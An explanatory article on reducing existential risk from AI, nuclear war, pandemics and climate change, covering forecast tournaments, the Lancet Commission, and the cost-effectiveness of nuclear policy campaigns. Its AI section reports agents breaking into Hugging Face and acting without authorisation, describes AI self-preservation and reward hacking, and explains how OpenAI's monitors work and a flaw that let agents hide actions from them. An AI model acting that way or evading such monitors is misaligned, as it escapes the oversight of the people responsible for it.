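# Reducing existential risk: what individuals, organisations and governments can do about AI, nuclear, biological and climate threats

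## What is existential risk, and what would reduce it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed over 3% of the world's population, which makes it a global catastrophe by most standards, but it came nowhere near ending the species. A collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt would be an existential catastrophe, as would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

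The difference matters when someone has to choose what to work on. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the non-profit careers adviser 80,000 Hours, supplies the numbers for an example. Suppose a world of 10 billion people faces a 3% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance of a disaster that kills one billion. The expected deaths are 300 million from extinction and 100 million from the smaller disaster. A programme that removed the smaller disaster entirely would prevent more expected deaths (100 million) than one that cut the extinction risk by a quarter (75 million). The order reverses for anyone who also counts people not yet born. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom the article quotes, estimated that some 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasts about 10 million years, as a successful species might. Cutting the extinction risk by a quarter lowers it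 by 0.75 percentage points, and 0.75% of 500 trillion is nearly four trillion. Readers who doubt that possible people should count as much as living ones will reject the second calculation, and much of the disagreement about priorities starts there.

### How each threat could kill on a global scale

People could misuse advanced AI to design biological weapons, operate nuclear weapons or attack hospitals and banks with ransomware. An AI system with its own goals could also cause harm without human misuse if it gained access to money, infrastructure or machinery and worked to disempower the people who might stop it. The October 2026 report of the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an international panel set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes both possibilities in passages quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Forecasters tend to rate extinction from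 AI as more likely than extinction from nuclear war. One reason may be that a capable hostile system, unlike the soot from a nuclear war, could adapt to whatever survivors tried. The evidence is thin, though. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* repeats the Commission's caveat that no malicious AI event of truly global magnitude has happened yet.

Nuclear war would kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and then probably through hunger. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for long enough to ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Scientists don't yet know how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. 80,000 Hours concludes from modern climate models that a winter severe enough to kill everyone is very unlikely, but that even a mild one could cause mass starvation. The main worries are therefore mass death and the collapse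 of states, with extinction a remote possibility.

Engineered pandemics pose a much greater existential risk than natural ones. A natural pandemic could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but humanity has survived many of them. An engineered pathogen could be as contagious as the 1918 influenza, have a much higher death rate and spread undetected for a long time, so extinction is at least conceivable. Its makers would not need the huge factories or rare materials that make nuclear weapons fairly easy to control.

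Extreme climate change would kill people through heat, failed harvests, flooding and the conflicts that follow. It looks unlikely to directly cause human extinction, and 80,000 Hours doubts that even 13°C of warming would do so. Climate change adds to existential risk largely as a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of catastrophe from other causes such as war.

### How likely is each?

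The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose goals diverge from those of its makers), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Including other and unforeseen causes, he put the total at 1 in 6. He gave asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars a combined chance of only 1 in 10,000, which is why work on existential risk concentrates on dangers that people create. These figures are Ord's own very rough guesses, and William MacAskill, another philosopher, puts the chance of extinction this century at around 1%.

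The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament replaced the single judge with a crowd. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts. The participants then argued with one another in teams and could revise their numbers. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in world population below 5,000. For nuclear weapons the median forecasts after the debate were these:

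| Group (number of forecasters) | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts (13) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |
| General existential-risk experts (14–15) | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| College graduates, in a separate survey (478) | 4% | 6% | 10% | 2% |

On extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.4% and AI specialists 3%, according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*.

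Months of argument did not close the gap between the two groups. In their written reasoning on nuclear risk, forecasters disagreed first about the base rate, or how often such events have happened before. No nuclear catastrophe as the tournament defined it has ever occurred, so one possible starting point is zero. Counting hostile uses of nuclear weapons instead gives one or two in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki are treated as one event or two. One team remarked that the choice of base rate alone could shift an estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters who took the near misses of the Cold War seriously tended to give higher estimates. On extinction, the sharpest disagreement was about nuclear winter. Some expected a limited war between India and Pakistan to cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would do so. A few suspected that researchers'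 sympathy for arms control had biased the models.

People who study extinction for a living mostly chose the work because they already thought the danger was large, so 80,000 Hours expects their estimates to skew high. Superforecasters do not have this selection bias, but they earned their reputation on questions that were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

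The difference between 0.4% and 0.5% is therefore not a sound basis for any conclusion. Ratios are somewhat more reliable. Superforecasters and specialists differ about sevenfold on the level of risk, yet both consider extinction from AI roughly five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Someone choosing between those two causes could use that ratio without settling which group is right about the level. But the ratio comes from participants in a single tournament, and Ord's is a hundred to one. His high total reflects his view of AI and engineered pandemics rather than general pessimism, since his nuclear figure (0.1%, for a broader outcome than extinction) is close to the superforecasters' and well below the nuclear experts'.

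### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The most recent large assessment comes from the Lancet Commission, chaired by Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. They presented the report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The Commission's deliberately broad definition of a threat covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. For each threat, the Commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one, from 2025 to 2100, and measured the gap in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

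Seventeen threats met the Commission's threshold. Fifteen of them each account for more than a billion avoidable DALYs, which the Commission equates with two COVID-19 pandemics. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists these fifteen: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. The Commission ranked the other two higher, as the only threats with "extinction potential" before 2100. They are malicious AI, including AI-designed bioweapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine.

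To reach that top tier, a threat had to be able to kill everyone and have a real chance of happening this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were too unlikely to qualify. The Commission left out mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life) because nobody has made it and it is too early to quantify the danger. Climate change stayed in the lower tier, although Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, a personal newsletter, reports that the Commission sees a real extinction risk from it in later centuries.

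Measured in avoidable DALYs, obesity (23.1 billion) is far ahead of malicious AI (10.4 billion) and nuclear conflict (9.35 billion). Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana*, a Brazilian newspaper report, gives the nuclear figure and puts climate change at 1.89 billion. But obesity cannot cause extinction, and the DALY count stops in 2100, so it leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent. The figures also cannot be added together, because one person's lost years may appear under several threats. The Commission says it does not mean to rank the threats.

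Anderson found that the 2026 report takes its AI probabilities, 0.4% and 3%, from the 2022 tournament, so they do not independently confirm the earlier estimates. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some people in the industry now give far higher numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. One insider's opinion is weak evidence about the true probability, but it does show that the old medians are a poor guide to what specialists believe today.

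### Prevention, response and resilience

An estimate of total risk gives no hint of where to intervene. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offered a way to take the total apart. For a threat to cause extinction, humanity has to fail three times over. Prevention fails if the catastrophe starts, response fails if it then spreads to a global scale, and resilience fails if the global disaster goes on to kill everyone. The probability of extinction is the product:

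P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it goes global, if it starts) × P(nobody survives, if it goes global)

Suppose that a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of getting loose this century, that an outbreak has a 20% chance of spreading despite all attempts to contain it, and that the resulting global pandemic has a 5% chance of leaving no survivors. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three factors halves the total to 0.05%. Better laboratory security, faster vaccines and well-stocked refuges are therefore equally valuable if each halves its own factor, and it makes sense to spend money where halving a factor costs least. A second halving of any factor lowers the total only from 0.05% to 0.025%, so the absolute gain shrinks as the other defences improve.

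The tournament's nuclear forecasts fit this scheme fairly well. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough figure for the last factor, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction. That figure is just under 2% for superforecasters and about 7% for nuclear experts. It is rough because a ratio of two medians is not itself anyone's forecast. The groups differ twofold on how likely a nuclear catastrophe is and nearly fourfold on how likely it would then be to cause extinction. Research on nuclear winter and on feeding people without sunlight is directly relevant to the larger disagreement.

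Each factor in the formula is conditional on the one before, so multiplying three separate estimates can give the wrong answer. For example, the response to a pandemic would be weaker if the pandemic started during a great-power war. The formula also covers only extinction, so the risk of an unshakeable dictatorship would need a different breakdown. A hostile AI system might attack all three defences at once, which would make prevention more important.

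### How a small annual risk accumulates

Small annual risks are easy to underestimate because they accumulate. If a catastrophe has probability p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The risk over a century is 9.5% at 0.1% a year and 63% at 1% a year. The superforecasters' estimate of a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 1,900. If that rate held for 500 years, the total risk would be 22%.

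Lasting reductions therefore matter far more than brief ones. If the annual risk is 1%, eliminating it for one year lowers the total risk over a century only from 63.4% to 63.0%, whereas keeping it at 0.5% throughout lowers the total to 39%. Real risks vary over time, however, and a two-week crisis can carry as much risk as decades of ordinary conditions.

History gives only a rough idea of p, the annual probability of a catastrophe. Some tournament forecasters used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper limit on the annual probability, at 95% confidence, at 3/n after n years without an event. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year, which compounds to 98% over a century. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the record since 1945 cannot by itself rule it out.

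### Who can act

A lever is a point at which someone can influence one of these probabilities. Personal levers are a person's own work, money and vote; institutional levers are what an organisation does; policy levers are laws, treaties and public spending. All three were involved in an incident during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to 80,000 Hours, American ships dropped dummy depth charges on a Soviet submarine whose captain, out of radio contact, believed that war had begun and ordered a nuclear strike. He needed the approval of other senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov made that choice himself, but he could block the strike only because a procedure on board required his consent, and the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo because a government had decided that it should.

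Very few people will ever be in Arkhipov's position. Most individuals can reduce existential risk by influencing what organisations or governments do. For example, a biologist can take a job at a company that makes synthetic DNA and tighten its checks on customers, and a voter can back a party that would make such checks compulsory.

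## How can one action change the odds of a catastrophe?

A donor can make nuclear war less likely only indirectly, for example by paying people to write proposals and brief officials. A government may then adopt a policy it would otherwise have ignored, and the policy may stop a crisis from becoming a war. A theory of change is a chain of causes like this one, stated clearly enough for other people to test each link.

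Most work on existential risk depends on three steps: resources produce an output, the output changes somebody's decision, and the decision reduces a hazard. Any step can fail. A research group may spend its grant on a report that nobody needed, or a minister may ignore an excellent one. A government may install a hotline to a rival's capital, but the rival's leader may not answer in a crisis. Evidence also gets scarcer with each step. Reports are easy to count, and governments usually make their policies public, but nobody can directly observe whether a policy prevented a war, so we have to rely mostly on estimates of how much a decision reduced the hazard.

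### The formula

For a measure that somebody has to adopt, the chain reduces to one multiplication:

absolute reduction in risk = baseline risk × relative effect of the measure × change in the probability of adoption

The baseline risk is the chance of catastrophe without the measure. The relative effect is the fraction of that risk that the measure would remove once in force. The change in the probability of adoption is the campaigner's own contribution, and money and reports matter only as far as they change that probability. Suppose the baseline risk is 2%, the measure would halve it, and a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 20%. The campaign then reduces the risk by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Adopting the measure would reduce it by 1 percentage point, ten times as much.

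The relative effect must include only the change in risk that the action causes. Two rivals that sign an arms treaty have probably already begun to get on better, so the risk of war between them would be lower after the signing even if the treaty did nothing. Crediting the treaty with the whole drop would overstate its effect. The formula also treats adoption as all or nothing, but governments often adopt only part of a proposal and enforce only part of what they adopt.

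### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. In the example above, the measure had a 10% chance of adoption before anyone campaigned for it. If the campaign doubles that chance to 20% and the government adopts the measure, there is a 50% chance that it would have done so without the campaign. A campaign group that took full credit for every such success would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

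Replaceability is the same idea applied to people and money. Suppose 20 equally productive staff run the campaign, so each accounts for half a percentage point of the ten-point rise. If the runner-up for one of those jobs would have done it 80% as well, the person who took it adds only a tenth of a point. The total effect of the hire is larger if the runner-up does something else useful instead. Similarly, if a donor makes a grant that another funder was about to make, the counterfactual impact of the grant is whatever the other funder does with the freed money.

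### A survey of nuclear experts

Estimates of all three terms for the same threat are rare. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides them for nuclear war. The study was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a programme of PAX sapiens. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, a much lower threshold than the 10% of humanity used in the 2022 tournament.

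The researchers first interviewed 14 specialists to find out which future events would change their minds about the danger. In spring 2024 they surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the risk, and that summer they surveyed nearly all of them again about policies. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of reasoning.

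The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would more than double the risk of catastrophe. Their median forecast would stay the same after a summit between hostile states or an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so a diplomatic success is not proof that the risk has fallen.

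For the policy survey, participants estimated how much each of six measures would itself change the risk, ignoring what its adoption might reveal about relations between states. They also estimated the chance that governments would adopt it, first as things stood and then if a nonprofit team received $500 million to campaign for it. These are the medians:

| Measure | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million, experts | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million, superforecasters |
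|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network (secure links between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states) | 25% | 15% | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews (each nuclear-armed state examines its own risk of accidental or mistaken use) | 20% | 10% | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
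| Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| A treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

If the six effects were independent, the experts' separate estimates would combine to cut the risk by about 65%. Their median estimate for the whole package was only 50%, presumably because they expect some overlap, such as two safeguards that would each stop the same false alarm from starting a war.

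Some respondents, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters, expected that ending sole authority would raise the risk. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* argues that nobody knows whether many proposals, including smaller arsenals, would do more good than harm. A successful campaign for one of these proposals could therefore do harm.

### What $500 million would buy

The survey's two favourite measures were the communications network and the failsafe reviews. For the network, the experts' medians give 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.00125, a reduction of 0.125 percentage points. An event that killed exactly 10 million people would then cost 12,500 fewer lives on average, at $40,000 per life saved. The same calculation for both groups and both measures gives:

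| Campaign and group | Calculation | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 | 0.125 | 12,500 | $40,000 |
| Network, superforecasters | 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.08 | 0.012 | 1,200 | $417,000 |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.15 | 0.15 | 15,000 | $33,000 |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.03 | 0.003 | 300 | $1.7 million |

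The $500 million pays only for the campaign. Governments would still have to build the network and carry out the reviews, and the table leaves out those costs.

The two groups' estimates differ about tenfold for the network and fiftyfold for failsafe reviews. The fiftyfold gap is the product of three smaller ones. Experts give a baseline risk five times as high, expect the reviews to be twice as effective, and think the money would raise the chance of adoption by five times as many percentage points. The disagreement about adoption is therefore as large as the much better-known disagreement about the likelihood of nuclear war. It may also be easier to study, since campaigns to change government policy, unlike nuclear wars, have a history that researchers can examine. Respondents who doubted that every state would carry out a review said North Korea and Israel were likely to refuse.

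### Why medians multiply badly

Multiplying medians can give a number that hardly any respondent would endorse. For example, three forecasters might put the baseline risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and think a measure would cut it by 50%, 25% and 0% respectively. Multiplying the median risk of 5% by the median cut of 25% gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. But the reductions implied by each forecaster's own answers are 0.5, 1.25 and 0 percentage points, with a median of 0.5.

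Williams and colleagues also calculated each respondent's absolute cut before taking the median, which shows how much this matters. For the network, the experts' median cut was 0.85 percentage points, while multiplying gives 1.25. For failsafe reviews, the median was 0.5, while multiplying gives 1.0. For the fissile material treaty, the median was 0.01, while multiplying gives 0.45, a 45-fold overestimate, because many experts thought the treaty would do nothing.

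The adoption figures have the same problem. The experts' medians for the network rise from 15% to 25%, but the median expert thought that the money would multiply the chance by only 1.4, which would take it from 15% to 21%. Using these within-person figures for the absolute cut and the multiplier changes the results considerably:

| Campaign and group | Reduction from separate medians (points) | Reduction from within-person figures (points) | Cost per life from within-person figures |
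|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 0.125 | 0.051 | $98,000 |
| Network, superforecasters | 0.012 | 0.003 | $1.7 million |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 0.15 | 0.038 | $133,000 |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 0.003 | 0.0028 | $1.8 million |

With the corrected figures, the gap between the groups falls from fiftyfold to about thirteenfold on failsafe reviews and widens from tenfold to seventeenfold on the network. The experts' figures also now put the network ahead of failsafe reviews. When the researchers asked directly where respondents would put the $500 million, 70% of experts ranked the network among their top three measures and 61% ranked failsafe reviews there, which fits the new order. The corrected figures are only somewhat better, because they still multiply medians, and the difference between $98,000 and $133,000 is too small to decide between the two campaigns.

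A median may also be the wrong summary for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average. The experts' quartiles imply a mean baseline risk of at least 6%, and the mean is probably much higher because a minority gave very high forecasts. Whether the donor should use the mean depends on how much they trust that minority.

### From 10 million deaths to extinction

Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and they expect much of the benefit of preventing one to come from avoiding rare, extreme outcomes. If the average catastrophe killed 100 million, every cost per life in the tables would fall by 90%.

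For extinction, the estimates need to be corrected downward instead. If about 7% of nuclear catastrophes end in extinction, as the nuclear experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament implied, the network campaign's estimated effect falls from 0.125 percentage points to about 0.009, or 1 in 11,000. At the superforecasters' figure of just under 2%, their estimate falls from 0.012 points to about 0.00024, or 1 in 400,000. Even these results are generous, because the tournament defined a catastrophe more strictly than the survey did. Both calculations also assume that the network would prevent the largest wars as reliably as smaller ones, which the survey did not cover. A hotline may help more when leaders have misread an alarm than when one of them has decided on an all-out attack.

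### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2045 for almost two decades, and even then we will learn little from one outcome about whether 1% or 5% was right. So far, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and the most accurate participants held no consistent view on long-term risks. Median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, which is a reason to start from the medians even though multiplying them causes problems.

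Limited evidence suggests that expertise helps with longer-range forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. It is unclear which of these tasks is more like forecasting a nuclear war.

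As a substitute test, the 2024 survey asked participants to guess what the median expert would say. The results do not clearly favour either the more worried or the less worried experts. Those who guessed worst about the risk of catastrophe put that risk at a median of 25%, compared with 2% for those who guessed best, which might be a reason to discount the highest forecasts. But for events due by 2030, the experts who guessed well tended to be the more worried ones.

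The choice of participants also matters, because few had direct experience inside Russia, China or the two Koreas, and Russia, China and North Korea would all have to join the network. The researchers acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, while some experts believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

### What happens when the chain gets longer

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, tests whether a long chain of estimates is more rigorous than a single guess about the whole world. In 2024 the researchers held three one-day workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters completed the exercise. Participants in each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

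For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next. The thresholds were 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on a US state. Participants could also add routes that skipped a threshold. The researchers then combined the answers into a probability of all-out nuclear war.

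For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest results differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Much of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement in the result. A theory of change with many uncertain links has the same weakness.

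Participants were also more confident than their discussions had suggested. On average, their estimates implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular route out of sixteen. Yet in every crisis they picked at least five different routes as the most likely, so most of them must have been wrong.

The researchers calculated which step had the most leverage, meaning the one where a 1% cut in probability would most reduce the chance of all-out war. Results were largely consistent across the workshops, placing this step near the top of the ladder, after somebody had already used a nuclear weapon. But when asked for a practical way to make their own highest-leverage step less likely, participants often struggled, and mostly proposed measures they would probably have suggested anyway. A high-leverage step is of little use to a donor if nobody knows what to do about it. Early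 nuclear alerts looked more promising, because governments can learn from past alerts and the participants' numbers implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert.

### The case for using numbers anyway

The Carnegie Endowment researchers want forecasting to continue. They attribute the spread in estimates mainly to a real disagreement about how wars escalate, which would exist even if experts didn't share their numbers. They ask forecasters to publish the range of individual estimates along with the consensus, so that a president who hears "5%" also hears that some advisers said 0.01% and others 40%.

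Verbal estimates can hide such differences. Williams and colleagues recount that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", and he reportedly took the odds to be favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. Precision also seems to improve accuracy. Another 2018 study found that numerical forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad ranges resembling verbal categories.

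Governments already act on estimates of nuclear risk, whether or not anyone has examined them. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious, and that such fears partly explained why the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

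Donors are in a similar position. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, argues that they have to look for leverage despite deep uncertainty about nuclear risk. They can at least use rough numbers to find out which uncertainties matter to the decision. On the estimates above, the campaign for a communications network costs between $40,000 and $1.7 million per life saved, if a catastrophe kills 10 million people. A donor whose limit is $200,000 per life therefore has to decide whether the experts or the superforecasters are right, while one willing to pay $2 million can go ahead either way.

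## What can be done about advanced AI?

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses a system to do harm, and the system works as that person wants. In loss of control, a system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody stops it in time. A measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. For example, a perfectly obedient system would remove the danger of loss of control, but a terrorist could still use it to do harm.

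People could lose control of an AI system that is neither conscious nor hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a system that plans ahead might acquire resources or keep itself running because both help it complete its task. Whether this happens depends on the system's objective and the limits placed on it. The paper also describes a slower loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. If that loss became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

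Developers can make misuse harder by training models to refuse dangerous requests (help with a pathogen, for instance), watching for suspicious users and guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's filters. To reduce the risk of losing control of a system, developers can try to give it the right goals, restrict what it can access, monitor what it does and keep the ability to shut it down. Independent tests, incident reports and a legal power to block a model help against both misuse and loss of control. Competition increases both risks because a company racing its rivals has less time for this work.

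### What 272 experts expect from such measures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much these efforts might achieve. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

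The researchers divided AI risk into 24 kinds, and participants rated only those they knew well. For each one they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

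| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (skills such as deception or weapons design, whoever or whatever turns them to harm) | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (deliberate misuse) | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
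| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, the number above 10% fell to five, but none fell below 5%. The experts expected mitigations to reduce the risks from deliberate misuse and misalignment by roughly the same proportion.

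This study defined a catastrophe as an event causing more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. That is much smaller than an existential catastrophe, and one very bad cyberattack might cause such losses without threatening anybody's survival. Earlier forecasting tournaments, including the stricter one of 2022, gave estimates of only 0.01–0.35% for 2030. This study's participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, so their estimates may skew high.

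The table also can't show which measures work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so each expert could imagine a different package, and they did not ask how well each measure would work. For the policy campaign formula, the study provides a rough relative effect of 40–60% on a lesser kind of disaster, but it does not address whether anyone will adopt the measures.

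### Alignment research, monitoring and outside tests

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, or behave well in training but differently in new conditions. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent these problems, such as better-designed rewards, closer supervision and tools for seeing what is happening inside a model.

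Current methods do not reliably keep the most capable AI systems within the limits set for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking skills. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

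Monitoring is the second line of defence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the whole sequence. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Even when everything works, a fast agent could therefore have most of an hour to act before anyone stops it. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

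Outside testers can find what a company has missed. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research discovered several weaknesses inside OpenAI, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The testers needed inside access, because nobody could have found these flaws by chatting with the finished product. They had no authority to require fixes, however, so OpenAI decided what to do about the problems they reported.

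Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because testers may fail to draw the ability out or never try the conditions in which it appears. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence if the model could behave differently when observed.

### Developers' safety policies

Leading developers have published rules under which they will add specified safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached a set level of dangerous capability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds such rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with named decision-makers and commitments to halt when safeguards are missing.

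AI companies usually write their own safety rules, run the tests and judge the results, so they can also change the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, which is a serious argument for the change. But a pledge that lapses in a close race offers no protection when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

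Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. The blogger known as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Rivals that copied those standards would still be unsafe, and Anthropic's progress also pushes them to build more powerful systems sooner.

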